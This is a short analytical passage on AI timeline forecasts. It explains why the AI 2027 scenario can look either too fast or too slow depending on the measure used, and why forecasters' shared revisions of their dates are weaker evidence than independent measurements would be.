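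The *AI 2027* scenario can look too slow or too fast, depending on the measure. Thezvi says METR's findings at Anthropic put progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says it overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that agents can do. Both could be right, because Thezvi is comparing the pace of research and Naam is comparing the length of tasks that agents finish alone.

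Once forecasters agree on what event to predict, their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether success on well-specified tasks will carry over to choosing and judging research, and whether faster research will keep speeding up further research. Forecasters often change their minds about this together. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, which tracks forecasts of human-level AI, almost everyone who revised a date in 2025 moved it later, and everyone who revised one between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They were probably reacting to the same few model releases, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be.
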